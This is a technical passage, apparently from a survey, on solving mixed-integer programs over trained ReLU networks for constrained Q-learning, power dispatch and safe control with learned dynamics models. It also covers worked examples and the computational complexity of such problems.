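Ryu and colleagues examined whether finding the exact maximum is worth the extra computation. Their framework, CAQL (continuous action Q-learning), can use any method for the maximisation in the training targets. They compared a MILP solver with gradient ascent and with the cross-entropy method, which samples many actions, keeps the best and samples again around them. They tested these on six simulated control tasks, from a pendulum with one action variable to a humanoid with 17, and the only constraints were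 limits on each action variable. They kept the MILPs small by using a Q-network with two hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons, and they shortened episodes from the usual 1,000 steps to 200.

On the five larger tasks, the MILP solver's median time per maximisation ranged from 71 to 263 milliseconds. Gradient ascent took about 0.1 milliseconds and the cross-entropy method at most 0.64.

Exact maximisation gave the highest average return of the three methods in seven of the 14 combinations of task and action range. These included all six combinations for the pendulum and the one-legged hopper, which have the fewest action variables. When each of the hopper's action variables could range from $-0.5$ to 0.5, the average return was 412 with the MILP solver, 342 with gradient ascent and 343 with the cross-entropy method. For the humanoid, with a range of $-0.25$ to 0.25, the average return was 460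 with the MILP solver and 623 with gradient ascent. All these returns have standard deviations above 100, so each comparison is weak evidence on its own, but the advantage of exact maximisation tends to disappear as the number of action variables grows.

Ryu and colleagues suspect that the small network could not represent the Q-function accurately on the harder tasks, and that the network's exact maximum was therefore a misleading training target. An optimiser searching any learned function can select points that appear optimal only because of such errors.

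To save time, CAQL chose its actions with a separate network that had learned to imitate the maximiser. The reported returns come from those actions, so the experiment shows how exact maximisation affects training but not how it would affect the choice of actions.

CAQL also includes three ways to reduce the work:

- **Dynamic tolerance** lets the solver stop at a wide optimality gap early in training, when the Q-network is still inaccurate, and narrows the gap later. In five tests with the MILP solver it reduced the median solving time every time, in one case from 146 to 29 milliseconds. The average return rose in four of the five.
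- **Dual filtering** first computes a cheap upper bound on the maximum from a convex relaxation of the ReLUs. In one variant of Q-learning, an example affects training only if its target exceeds the current estimate. If even the upper bound leaves the target below that estimate, the exact maximum is unnecessary.
- **Clustering** groups similar next states, solves the problem for one state in each group, and estimates the maximum for the others by linear approximation.

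Ryu and colleagues tested filtering and clustering only with gradient ascent. Filtering removed between 3% and 27% of the maximisations. Adding clustering removed up to 81%, but on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, skipping about half of the maximisations this way reduced the return from 849 to 445.

### Power dispatch

MIP-DQN uses a MILP solver only after training. Hou and colleagues train a Q-network and an actor together, with a penalty for power imbalance in the reward, then discard the actor and use the solver to choose actions. Their simulated energy system has three generators, a battery, solar panels and a connection to the main grid that carries at most 30 kW. Every hour the controller sets the power of the generators and the battery. The Q-network has three hidden layers of 64 neurons, so encoding it takes at most 192 binary variables.

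The researchers trained on the first three weeks of each month and tested on days from the rest. They compared the method with DDPG, TD3 and PPO, standard algorithms that choose actions with a policy network. They also compared its cost with that of an optimal schedule calculated with perfect knowledge of the next 24 hours.

Hou, Salazar Duque and colleagues (2023), in *A Constraint Enforcement Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Optimal Energy Storage Systems*, extended the method to five batteries in a distribution network with 34 nodes. The controller sets the batteries' charging and discharging every 15 minutes and has to keep voltages within 5% of their nominal value. The extension adds a MILP to three existing algorithms: DDPG, TD3 and SAC. Both studies report results for 30 test days:

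| Problem | Controller | Cost above the perfect-forecast optimum | Violations | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generators and battery | MIP-DQN | 13.7% | none | 17 s |
| | TD3 | 31.5% | 0.06 MW imbalance | 4.9 s |
| | DDPG | 47.3% | 0.14 MW imbalance | 4.3 s |
| | PPO | 52.4% | 0.15 MW imbalance | 4.3 s |
| Five batteries | DDPG with MILP | 10.4% | none | 43 s |
| | TD3 with MILP | 13.2% | none | 57 s |
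| | SAC with MILP | 19.3% | none | 57 s |
| | TD3 | 28.5% | 33 voltage violations | 16 s |
| | DDPG | 34.3% | 45 voltage violations | 16 s |

The times in the battery study cover a day of 96 decisions, so the MILP versions need about half a second per decision. The 17 seconds for MIP-DQN cover at least one day of 24 hourly decisions, so each takes less than a second. Both are fast enough for schedules that change every 15 minutes or every hour. Hou and colleagues note that the solving time depends on the size of the Q-network, not the size of the energy system, although a larger system may well need a larger network.

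The zero imbalance is weak evidence of how well the network learned. The MILP and the simulator use the same balance equation with the same load and solar figures, so every action the solver returns also balances in the simulator. A Q-network with random weights would also have produced zero imbalance, as long as each problem had a feasible solution.

Cost is the better measure of learning. Part of the 13.7% extra cost is unavoidable for any controller without a forecast, and part comes from errors in the Q-network. In one schedule, MIP-DQN ran the most expensive generator at the peak hour, although the optimal schedule did not. Hou and colleagues suggest that the action with the highest Q-value was not the best one.

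The battery study isolates the solver's effect more clearly, because the versions with and without a MILP were trained the same way. In DDPG, the actor was evidently poor at maximising its own Q-network, since replacing the actor with the solver reduced the excess cost from 34.3% to 10.4%, even though the solver also had to respect the voltage limits.

The voltage result warrants more caution than the power balance, because voltages depend on the batteries' power through the power-flow equations, which contain products of variables and so do not fit into a MILP. Hou and colleagues list the voltage limits among their MILP's constraints, but not the equations that relate voltage to the batteries' power. The voltage guarantee can be no better than the linear model that replaces those equations.

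### Choosing combinations

Xu and colleagues apply the same idea to restless bandits, which are planning problems with many "arms", such as patients, whose states keep changing whether or not anyone intervenes. At each step the planner decides which arms to act on. The algorithm, SEQUOIA, handles four versions. In one, a health campaign reaches several patients at once. In the others, the planner must match workers to patients by their free hours, respect each worker's capacity, or find a route through a network of locations.

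The Q-network had two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the problems had 20, 40 or 100 arms. SEQUOIA earned 24.8% more reward on average than the existing methods. Most of these planned only one step ahead, since Xu and colleagues knew of no other reinforcement learning algorithm that could handle such actions. Xu and colleagues designed the simulated patients so that planning only one step ahead would not be optimal. The benefit of planning further ahead could therefore be smaller on other problems.

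The solver also outperformed a greedy search over the same trained Q-network. Xu and colleagues tested a version that built each action one component at a time. Even under capacity limits, where this shortcut worked best, it earned 12.1% less reward than SEQUOIA.

Unlike MIP-DQN, SEQUOIA also solves MILPs during training. A run of 1,000 episodes with 20 steps each and 32 examples per update would require solving 640,000 MILPs. Xu and colleagues trained for 100 episodes and reduced the work by first fitting the network to immediate rewards, which take little computation to obtain from their simulator, and by storing solutions for reuse. Training still took 25.5 minutes with 20 arms and almost eight hours with 100. A network with 128 hidden units instead of 32 took about ten times as long to train.

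### Constraints imposed only at deployment

If a controller adds constraints only after training, its Q-network overestimates the value of any action whose return depends on later actions that the constraints forbid. This happens because the maximum in the standard training target ranges over all actions, so $Q(s,a)$ is trained to estimate the return with every later action available.

Kalweit and colleagues prove with a small example that checking safety only when acting, and not when learning the values, can lead to a worse choice even when every action taken is safe. At a fork, one path leads to a reward of 2. The other leads to a second fork, where one branch passes through an unsafe state to a reward of 3 and the other leads safely to a reward of 1. Ordinary Q-learning gives the second path a value of 3. A controller that checks safety only when acting takes that path, because the first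 step is safe. It then cannot take the unsafe branch, so it ends with a reward of 1 instead of 2.

The remedy is to apply the constraints in the training target too:

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'\in C(s')}Q(s',a'),$$

where $C(s')$ is the set of allowed actions in the next state. The value of the second path then falls to 1 during training, and the controller correctly chooses the path worth 2. In tests on larger versions of this example, the constrained target needed 25% to 90% fewer samples to find the best policy than ordinary Q-learning with a penalty for unsafe states. With a Q-network and continuous or combinatorial actions, however, each such target requires solving a constrained MILP.

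MIP-DQN retains the mismatch to keep training shorter. The penalty in its reward partly compensates, because the Q-network learns to give lower values to plans that depend on imbalance. Hou and colleagues mention solving the MILP at every training step as an alternative, but expect training to take longer.

SEQUOIA includes the constraints in its targets except in the routing problem, where it drops the routing constraints during training and keeps only the limit on the number of patients. With 100 arms, this reduces the number of action constraints from 4,043 to one and the number of action variables from 14,740 to 100. The resulting Q-values are computed as if the planner could later reach any set of patients within the limit, even if no route connects them.

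Yun and colleagues measured how much performance a policy can lose when its actions are corrected only after training, though they used a constraint layer instead of a MILP. On the drone task, a policy trained without the layer was completely safe once they added it, but it followed the reference path 41% to 45% less accurately than a policy trained with the layer from the start.

### What the guarantee covers

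Let $C(s)$ be the set of actions that satisfy all the constraints written into the MILP in state $s$. Any solution the solver finds gives an action in $C(s)$, up to numerical tolerance. If the solver also closes the optimality gap, no other action in $C(s)$ has a higher Q-value. If it stops early, the incumbent (the best solution found so far) may not have the highest Q-value, but its action still satisfies the constraints, so a controller with a fixed time limit can safely use it.

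The guarantee assumes that an allowed action exists. Hou and colleagues state this assumption in their proof for MIP-DQN, but their system could violate it. The three generators can't run below 10, 50 and 100 kW, so they always produce at least 160 kW. The battery can absorb up to 100 kW and the grid 30 kW. If the load minus solar output fell below 30 kW, no action would balance the system. With a full battery, that threshold would rise to 130 kW.

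A guarantee for the current step does not extend to later ones. Filling the battery in the morning can satisfy every constraint at that step and still leave the controller with no allowed action at noon. The Q-network may have learned to avoid such situations, but the MILP does not ensure that it has.

The guarantee also does not cover harms left out of the problem formulation. The MIP-DQN model, for example, assigns no operating cost to the battery, so nothing in the optimisation discourages battery wear. The guarantee depends on an accurate measured state as well: if the load changes within the hour, a schedule that balanced power for the measured load no longer does.

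Two methods from 2026 extend safety to later steps. Yun and colleagues allow an action only if a fixed backup policy could still bring the system into a small region known to be safe. They check this by simulating the backup policy forward from the current state. The guarantee covers all later steps, provided that the equations of motion are correct and the system starts in a state from which the backup policy can recover.

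In *Bridging RL and MPC for mixed-integer optimal control*, Wüthrich, Damle and colleagues (2026) treat problems that mix discrete and continuous decisions, such as pit stops and energy use in a Formula 1 race. A trained actor proposes the discrete decisions for several steps ahead. A conventional solver then optimises the continuous ones under the constraints, so no integer problem has to be solved during the race. They prove that if the first problem is feasible, all later ones are too, provided that some continuous action can keep the system within its limits whatever the discrete decisions are. That condition holds for pit stops, but not where a discrete decision can switch off a device that the system needs to stay safe. Avoiding the integer problem saves time, but the solver can't correct a poor discrete decision, whereas a MILP would search over those decisions as well.

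Both methods use known equations to predict the effects of an action. Without such equations, the model that predicts whether an action is safe must be learned from data.

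## Safety constraints that depend on a learned model of the system

A circuit limit such as $a_1+a_2\le1.2$ restricts the action directly. Many safety rules instead restrict the state that results from the action, such as the rules that a robot must not hit a wall and a car must stay in its lane. If nobody has reliable equations for the system's motion, a network called a dynamics model can learn to predict the next state from the current state and the action.

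Wei and Liu (2021), in *Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models*, embedded a dynamics model in an optimisation problem for tracking, in which a controller follows a reference path as closely as safety allows. With $F$ for the network's prediction, $A$ for the allowed actions and $S$ for the safe states, the controller solves this problem at every step:

$$\min_a\;\lVert s'-s^{\text{ref}}\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad s'=F(s,a),\quad a\in A,\quad s'\in S.$$

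The objective is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted state and the reference state, which takes only a few extra linear constraints to encode. The equation $s'=F(s,a)$ becomes the usual four inequalities per unstable neuron, with the current state $s$ as a constant.

In the two-device example, suppose that a temperature limit of 70 degrees replaces the circuit limit, and that a network with one neuron predicts the next temperature:

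$$\theta'=\theta+5\max(0,\;a_1+a_2-0.8).$$

At 68 degrees, the neuron's output can be at most 0.4, so the total power can be at most 1.2 and the best action is again $(1,0)$. At 69 degrees, the total can be at most 1, and $(1,0)$ is still allowed.

A Q-network in the objective never rules out an action, but a dynamics model in the constraints can rule out all of them.

Planning $T$ steps ahead requires the constraint $s_{t+1}=F(s_t,a_t)$ at every step, so the program must encode $T$ copies of the network. If each copy has 200 unstable neurons, a ten-step horizon needs 2,000 binary variables. Only the first copy has a known state as its input, so the later copies have wider pre-activation bounds and fewer stable neurons. Wei and Liu planned a single step, but specialised branch-and-bound methods now exist for longer horizons.

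### A safe step into a dead end

A vehicle is $p$ metres from a wall and moves towards it at $v$ metres per second, with $v$ at most 4. In each one-second step it covers $v$ metres, and the brakes can reduce its speed by up to 2. For simplicity, assume that the network has learned this exactly:

$$p'=p-v,\qquad v'=v-b,\qquad 0\le b\le2.$$

The safety rule is $p'\ge0$. At 9 metres and full speed, the one-step problem lets the vehicle keep its speed, because the predicted distance of 5 metres is safe. But from there even full braking can't prevent a collision, because the distance falls to 1 metre and then to $-1$.

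Persistent feasibility, also called recursive feasibility, means that a safe action exists now and will still exist at every later step. One way to secure it is to replace the original rule with a stricter one, here $p\ge2v$. If the vehicle satisfies this rule at a speed between 2 and 4, full braking gives

$$p'-2v'\;\ge\;(2v-v)-2(v-2)\;=\;4-v\;\ge\;0,$$

so it can satisfy the rule at the next step too. Below a speed of 2, it can stop within one step. The states with $p\ge2v$ therefore form a control invariant set: from every state in the set, some allowed action keeps the system inside it. The function $\phi=2v-p$, which is zero or negative exactly on this set, is a safety index.

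At 9 metres and full speed, the new rule requires $v'\le2.5$, so the vehicle has to brake at once. The rule is somewhat too strict, because it excludes a distance of 6 metres at full speed even though the vehicle could just stop in time.

### Searching for a safety index

With a trained network there is usually no such simple formula, so Wei and Liu search for an index automatically. For an obstacle at distance $d$, they use the form

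$$\phi=d_{\min}^{\,\alpha_1}-d^{\,\alpha_1}-\alpha_2\dot d+\beta,$$

where $d_{\min}$ is the required clearance and $\dot d$ is the rate at which the distance changes. The term with $\dot d$ makes the index stricter when the vehicle approaches quickly. Setting $d_{\min}=0$, $\alpha_1=1$, $\alpha_2=2$ and $\beta=0$ gives the index $2v-p$ from the example. The method works as follows:

1. Choose values for $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\beta$.
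2. Sample many states, 40,000 in the obstacle test, and check in each whether some allowed action satisfies $\phi(s')\le\max(0,\;\phi(s)-\gamma\,\Delta t)$. Here $\Delta t$ is the length of a step. The condition keeps a safe state safe and makes an unsafe one improve at a minimum rate $\gamma$.
3. Adjust the three values with an evolutionary algorithm until no sampled state lacks such an action.
4. Use the resulting index in place of the original safety rule when choosing actions. Because the index is curved, the solver uses a linear approximation around the current state, and a safety margin covers the approximation error.

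Wei and Liu tested the method on a simulated vehicle with four state variables, in 100 random tasks of each kind. They counted a task as a success if the vehicle never broke the original rule and never reached a state with no permitted action.

| Safety rule | Avoiding an obstacle | Following a target at a safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 0% | 43% |
| Index tuned by hand | 89% | 82% |
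| Index found by the search | 100% | 100% |

The 0% is partly due to the starting states, which Wei and Liu chose so that the original rule would fail. With the hand-tuned index, the vehicle never broke the original rule, and every failure was a state in which no action satisfied the index.

Finding no bad state among the samples does not prove that none exists between them. Wei and Liu prove that the index works everywhere if every state lies within a distance $\delta$ of a sample and every sample satisfies the condition with a margin of

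$$\epsilon=k_\phi(1+k_F\,\Delta t)\,\delta,$$

where $k_\phi$ and $k_F$ limit how fast the index and the network's output can change. In four dimensions, 40,000 samples amount to only about 14 values per variable, so $\delta$ is not small. The number of samples needed for a given $\delta$ grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

Wei and Liu measured solving times for tracking without the safety constraint. Each step took 0.36 seconds on average for a network with 100 ReLUs and 0.84 seconds for one with 200. The tracking error was below $10^{-8}$. Trying 100,000 random actions on the smaller network took 2.1 seconds and left an error of 0.012. In a separate test, they stopped the solver after 2 seconds, their limit for real-time control, and it did not finish for a network with 300 ReLUs in three hidden layers.

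### Computing an invariant set

A MILP can also check a whole box of states at once, including the states that sampling would miss. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) starts with the safe region and divides it into boxes. For each box, a MILP searches for one action that takes every state in the box back into the region. If a box fails, the algorithm splits it and tries the parts, discarding any that still fail at the smallest allowed size. Discarding parts shrinks the region, so boxes that passed before may now fail, and the algorithm repeats the check until a round removes nothing. The remaining boxes, if any, form a control invariant set.

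The controller then plans several steps ahead but requires only the first predicted state to lie in this set. This is enough because it carries out only the first action before solving again. If the system starts inside the set, every later problem has a solution.

The method was tested on keeping a car in its lane, using two state variables and a network of 12 hidden neurons. Computing the invariant set took 27 rounds and 5,478 MILPs, with a total solving time of about seven minutes. Afterwards, planning five steps ahead took 7.4 milliseconds on average. A smaller maximum steering angle gives the car fewer ways to recover, which shrinks the invariant set. The set covered the whole safe region when the maximum was 20 degrees, but only part of it when the maximum was 5 degrees.

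The method suits systems with few state variables. The test divided each of its two state variables into 32 intervals, which gives 1,024 boxes at the finest resolution. Four state variables at the same resolution would give about a million boxes, and six would give about a billion.

### Adding model error to the constraints

So far we have assumed that the network's prediction is exact. If the prediction in the temperature example can be off by up to 0.5 degrees, it has to stay at or below 69.5. At 69 degrees, this lowers the maximum total power from 1 to 0.9. The best action becomes $(0.9,\,0)$, and the optimal value falls from 1 to 0.9.

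*System-level Safety Guard* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to three kinds of error, each with a known limit: the network's prediction error, noise in the measured state, and differences between the chosen action and the one the system carries out. The network's input is then a box of possible values instead of a point, and the MILP carries lower and upper limits on each neuron's value from layer to layer. These limits depend on the chosen action, so they are variables too. Each neuron has three binary variables to record whether its range is entirely negative, entirely positive or spans zero.

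The last layer gives a box of possible next states. The MILP widens this box by the maximum prediction error and requires all of it to avoid every obstacle. If a solution exists and the prediction error stays within that maximum, the real next state is safe. The method may reject some safe actions because it bounds each neuron separately, which ignores how the neurons vary together and makes the box larger than necessary.

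In a simulated maze, a vehicle with a 12-neuron dynamics model avoided all collisions, and each decision took 0.14 seconds on average. But the method has a horizon of only one step and does not guarantee persistent feasibility.

*Robust Action Governor for Uncertain Piecewise Affine Systems with Non-convex Constraints* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) combines both requirements for systems that follow a different affine equation in each of several regions. Its method works backwards from the safe region to find a set of states from which some action always keeps the system in the set, under every allowed error. While the system runs, the governor changes a controller's proposed action as little as possible to keep the next state in this set. A ReLU network is also piecewise affine, but the method calculates the set one region at a time, which is impractical for a network with very many regions.

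### Sound over-approximation for real-time control

Solving times of a third of a second or more are too long for many robots. Hu, Lan and Liu (2024), in *Real-Time Safe Control of Neural Network Dynamic Models with Sound Approximation*, remove the binary variables and let each neuron's output take a range of values. They keep $h\ge g$ and $h\ge0$, and replace the two big-M constraints with a single upper limit. In its simplest form this limit is a straight line between the ends of the ReLU's graph:

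$$h\le\frac{U(g-L)}{U-L}.$$

This is the LP relaxation of the neuron. A quadratic limit is tighter. A neuron with $L=-1$ and $U=1$ outputs 0 at $g=0$, but the straight line allows values up to 0.5 and the quadratic curve allows values up to 0.25.

The approximation is sound, meaning that its range of predicted next states always contains the network's actual prediction. The controller can therefore stay safe by applying the safety constraint to the worst state in the range. This requires a stricter safety index, found with the same kind of search. The vehicle collided with the obstacle when the controller used the approximation with the ordinary index.

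They compared the method with Wei and Liu's exact encoding on networks with 100 neurons per layer. The error in this table is the distance between the next state that the solver planned and the one that followed, in the obstacle test with a linear objective:

| Layers | Exact: time | Straight line: time | Straight line: error | Quadratic: time | Quadratic: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.058 s | 0.003 s | 0.11 | 0.030 s | 0.07 |
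| 3 | 0.255 s | 0.008 s | 0.09 | 0.716 s | 0.03 |
| 4 | 151 s | 0.028 s | 0.09 | 2.76 s | 0.08 |

The exact encoding had errors of around $10^{-9}$. Hu and colleagues summarise the speed-up as 10 to 100 times, but in this table it is more than 5,000 times for the straight line with the deepest network. The quadratic limit makes the problem non-convex, and with three layers it was slower than the exact encoding.

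An error of 0.1 is substantial when the required clearance is 0.5. The error arises because the solver can pick any next state in the range, even one the network does not predict, so the vehicle follows its path less accurately. The worst-case constraint also makes the controller more cautious, and finding the index took 19.4 hours instead of 4.6. The experiments estimated the worst case by sampling instead of computing a proved bound, so the safety argument also has a gap in practice.

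More recent work changes the model so that no approximation of the ReLUs is necessary. Jung, Abuduweili and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Body Safe Control of Robotic Systems with Koopman Neural Dynamics*, train a network $\psi$ that adds further quantities to the state, so that the extended state $z=(s,\psi(s))$ approximately follows a linear equation:

$$z'=Pz+Ra.$$

The matrices $P$ and $R$ also come from training. The controller runs the network once on the measured state and then plans several steps ahead with the linear equation. It therefore needs no copies of the network and no binary variables. However, the model is less flexible, because an action has the same effect $Ra$ in every state. In a car, by contrast, turning the steering wheel has a larger effect at higher speed.

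The method was demonstrated on a real robot arm. Tuning a safety index to the learned model reduced the number of steps without a feasible action from 108 to 42 out of 4,000 with one obstacle, and from 632 to 113 with several. This improved persistent feasibility but did not guarantee it.

### From the learned model to the real system

Wei and Liu's index achieved its 100% success rates on a simulated vehicle that moved exactly as the network predicted. Wei and Liu used the network as the simulator to test the method separately from the model's accuracy, and they state that the same actions may be unsafe on the real system. The lane-keeping study also used its network to simulate the car and left model error to future work.

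Such a guarantee can fail for the vehicle in front of the wall if the road is wet and the brakes reduce the speed by only 1 per step instead of 2. At 8 metres and full speed, the vehicle satisfies $p\ge2v$, and the model predicts that full braking will lead to 4 metres and a speed of 2. The real speed is 3, so the MILP has no solution, and the vehicle hits the wall two steps later. The rule $p\ge4v$ allows for the weaker brakes, but it doubles the required distance at full speed from 8 to 16 metres.

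For the real system, the guarantee therefore needs a limit on the model's error that holds for every state and action the controller may use. In the maze test, Li, Li and colleagues used the largest error on their training set, but the error at other points could be larger. If the error changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, and every point in the region lies within $\delta$ of a tested one, the true maximum is at most the largest measured error plus $K\delta$. But $K$ depends on the real system, so it has to come from physical knowledge, not from the network. Statistical methods can instead give limits that hold with a stated probability.

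Even a carefully measured limit applies only under the conditions in which it was measured. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports a test of a learned safety filter, which corrects a planner's actions, on surfaces more slippery than those in its training data. With friction at 85% of the training value, the planner alone was unsafe on three of 16 obstacle layouts and the filtered system on none. At 70%, the planner was unsafe on seven and the filtered system on one, a failure that a guarantee for the original surface would not have covered.

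The limits on states and actions in the MILP should match the region where the network's error was measured. Otherwise the solver may choose an action outside that region that looks safe only because the network is wrong there.

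## Why solving time grows with the network

Branch and bound solves a linear program for every branch it examines, so its running time is roughly the number of branches multiplied by the time needed to solve each linear program. A larger network increases both. More neurons have an undecided state, which gives the solver more binary variables to split on. The LP relaxation becomes weaker, so the solver can discard fewer branches early. The constraints also contain many more coefficients, so each linear program takes longer to solve.

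### How many activation patterns are possible

The binary variables for $N$ unstable neurons can be set in $2^N$ ways, or about $1.3\times10^{30}$ for 100 neurons. Usually, most of these patterns match no input. In the earlier four-neuron network, for example, no input activates the fourth neuron without also activating the second.

For a network with one hidden layer and two inputs, one can count the possible patterns geometrically. Each neuron switches on or off along the straight line where its pre-activation is zero, and these lines cut the plane into the linear regions. The $k$-th line crosses each of the $k-1$ earlier lines at most once, so it passes through at most $k$ existing regions and splits each in two. Starting from one region, $n$ lines therefore produce at most $1+(1+2+\dots+n)$ regions, which is 5,051 for 100 neurons.

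With $d$ inputs (from here on $d$ counts inputs), the lines become hyperplanes, and the maximum is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n}{i}.$$

For 100 neurons and ten inputs, the sum is about $1.9\times10^{13}$. When there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the sum equals $2^n$ and every pattern can occur. Real networks often have fewer regions than the maximum. Fang and Serra draw a network with two inputs and five neurons that has 12 regions, although the maximum is 16.

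Adding layers raises the maximum number of regions. Within each region of the first layer, the first layer's outputs are affine functions of the input, so the second layer's neurons also switch along straight lines. They can cut each region into as many pieces as a first layer of the same width could cut the whole plane. With two inputs, two layers of 50 neurons allow up to $1{,}276^2$, or about 1.6 million, regions, compared with 5,051 for a single layer of 100 neurons. For $D$ hidden layers of $n$ neurons and $d$ inputs, the maximum grows like $n^{Dd}$.

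If all $d$ inputs are binary, the number of activation patterns is also at most $2^d$, however large the network is, because the inputs determine the state of every neuron.

A good bound can let the solver eliminate many regions at once, because a branch with three fixed binary variables covers every region that shares those three states. But the solver has no list of impossible patterns. It detects one only when the linear program of some branch has no solution, and a weak relaxation can delay this until the solver has fixed many more variables.

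### The relaxation gap in the worked example

The controller with two power levels shows where the weakness comes from. Under the circuit limit $a_1+a_2\le1.2$, its best action is $(1,0)$, with value 1. In the LP relaxation $z_1$ can be fractional, and the constraint $h_1\le0.5z_1$ requires only $z_1\ge2h_1$. Substituting the smallest allowed value, $z_1=2h_1$, into the other big-M constraint gives

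$$h_1\;\le\;g_1+1.5(1-2h_1)\;=\;a_1+a_2-3h_1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad h_1\le\frac{a_1+a_2}{4}.$$

The same steps for the second neuron give $h_2\le(1+a_1-a_2)/2$. Maximisation pushes both outputs up to these limits, so the relaxed problem is to maximise

$$\frac{3(a_1+a_2)}{4}+\frac{1+a_1-a_2}{2}\;=\;0.5+1.25a_1+0.25a_2 .$$

The relaxation's optimum is 1.80, at $a_1=1$ and $a_2=0.2$. The true optimum is 1.00, so the relaxation gap is 0.80. Most of the excess comes from the first neuron. Its pre-activation at this action is $-0.3$, so its real output is 0, but the relaxation allows an output of 0.3 with $z_1=0.6$, and the output layer multiplies this by three.

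The work needed to close the gap depends on which variable the solver splits on. If it splits on $z_1$, the branch with $z_1=1$ has no solution, because the first neuron needs a total power of at least 1.5. In the other branch the bound falls to 1.00, and the proof is complete after three linear programs. If the solver splits on $z_2$ instead, the branch with $z_2=1$ still has a bound of 1.75, because $z_1$ remains fractional. The solver must then split again, and it needs five linear programs in total. In a network with hundreds of neurons, the solver has to make this choice at every level of the search.

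For any neuron with bounds $L<0<U$, the relaxation overestimates the output most at $g=0$, where the excess can reach

$$\frac{U\,|L|}{U+|L|}.$$

Doubling both bounds doubles this excess. If the modeller had used $-10$ and 10 as the bounds for both neurons of the controller, the encoding would still be exact, but the relaxation's bound would be 19.95 instead of 1.80.

### How loose bounds compound across layers

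In a deeper network, the bounds of later neurons depend on those of earlier ones. The simplest method takes each earlier neuron's range separately and adds up the extremes. Without the circuit limit, the controller has $h_1$ between 0 and 0.5 and $h_2$ between 0 and 1, so this method gives an upper bound of 2.5 for $y=3h_1+h_2$. The real maximum is 1.5, because $h_1$ is largest at $(1,1)$, where $h_2$ is zero.

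Suppose that $y$ feeds a neuron in a second hidden layer, $h_3=\max(0,\,y-1.6)$. This neuron can never be active, but its calculated bounds are $-1.6$ and 0.9, so the encoding gives it an unnecessary binary variable and the relaxation allows any output up to $0.36y$. The relaxation also overestimates $y$, allowing it to reach 2.0. Together, the wide bounds and the overestimated input allow $h_3=0.72$, although the real output is always 0.

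Calculated ranges can widen quickly from layer to layer. For example, if each neuron in a layer of 100 has a range of width 1 and the weights average 0.1 in absolute value, the calculated range of every pre-activation in the next layer has width 10. If that range is centred on zero, the ReLU removes the negative half and leaves a width of 5. Three such layers multiply the width by 125. The real values usually vary far less, because positive and negative contributions partly cancel. Wide ranges are also more likely to include zero, so the solver can prove fewer neurons stable. Tighter bounds reduce both problems but require extra computation before the search.

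### Dense constraints

In many scheduling and routing problems, each constraint involves only a small share of the variables. The simplex method, which solvers typically use to update a linear program after each split, repeatedly solves systems of equations built from the constraints. If most coefficients are zero, it can skip most of the arithmetic.

A fully connected layer removes this advantage, because each neuron's equality has a coefficient for every neuron in the previous layer. *Scalable Solution of the Stochastic Multi-path Traveling Salesman Problem via Neural Networks* (Chou, Di Marco and Messina, 2026) embeds a network in a tour-planning problem with 105 locations. The network's inputs are 10,920 binary variables, one for each ordered pair of locations, and every first-layer neuron has a weight for each of them. By comparison, the constraint that a tour must leave a given location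 exactly once involves only 104 variables.

The number of coefficients depends on the network's shape as well as its size. The largest advertising networks, with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, had about a million weights. With the same inputs, twenty layers of 100 neurons would need as many binary variables but have only 191,700 weights. Each linear program takes less computation to solve for the deeper network, but its bounds can loosen over 20 layers. Pruning can remove coefficients without adding layers.

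### What complexity theory rules out

Part of the difficulty lies in the problem itself, whatever the encoding or solver. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that, for a network with one hidden layer and one output, deciding whether any input makes the output positive is NP-complete. This means that a proposed input can be checked quickly, but a fast method for finding one would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

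Their proof translates a problem about graphs into a network. Each edge of the graph has a positive or negative whole number as its weight. The task is to divide the nodes into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. The network has one input per node and two neurons per edge, which together compute an absolute difference:

$$f(x)=\sum_{\text{edges }\{i,j\}}w_{ij}\big(\max(0,x_i-x_j)+\max(0,x_j-x_i)\big)=\sum_{\text{edges }\{i,j\}}w_{ij}\,|x_i-x_j|.$$

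If the inputs are 1 for one group and 0 for the other, $|x_i-x_j|$ is 1 for the edges between the groups and 0 for the rest, so $f(x)$ is the total weight of the edges between the groups.

Other input values do not give the network another way to produce a positive output. Suppose three nodes have $w_{12}=2$, $w_{13}=-1$ and $w_{23}=-3$, and the input is $(3,1,0)$. Any threshold between 1 and 3 separates node 1 from the others, and this division has weight 1. Any threshold between 0 and 1 separates node 3 from the others, and this division has weight $-4$. Multiplying each weight by the length of its interval and adding the results gives $2\times1+1\times(-4)=-2$, which equals $f(3,1,0)$. The output is always a sum of this form, so it can be positive only if at least one division has positive weight.

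The problem remains hard on any set of inputs that contains a small ball, so restricting the inputs to a narrow box around one point does not make it easier in the worst case.

A small number of inputs does help. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, describe a method that lists all the linear regions:

1. Find the regions into which the first layer's neurons divide the input space, and record the affine function that the network computes up to that point in each one.
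2. Divide each region further along the boundaries of the next layer's neurons, keep the pieces that have an interior, and repeat for the remaining layers.
3. In each final region, solve one linear program to maximise the output under the linear constraints, and keep the best result.

The running time is $n^{Dd}$ times a polynomial in the size of the problem, so it is polynomial for one hidden layer and a fixed number of inputs. If each linear program takes a millisecond, solving one for each of the 5,051 regions of a network with 100 neurons and two inputs takes about five seconds. With ten inputs and the same number of neurons, it could take about 600 years. The method also assumes continuous decision variables, since integer ones would turn each linear program into a MILP.

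An algorithm might still avoid having $d$ in the exponent. The problem would be fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm could solve it in time $\rho(d)\cdot N^c$, where $N$ is now the size of the problem's description and $c$ is the same for every $d$. Even if $\rho$ grew very fast, a larger network with the same number of inputs would take only moderately longer. Froese and colleagues show that such an algorithm is unlikely to exist, because it could also be used to find cliques quickly.

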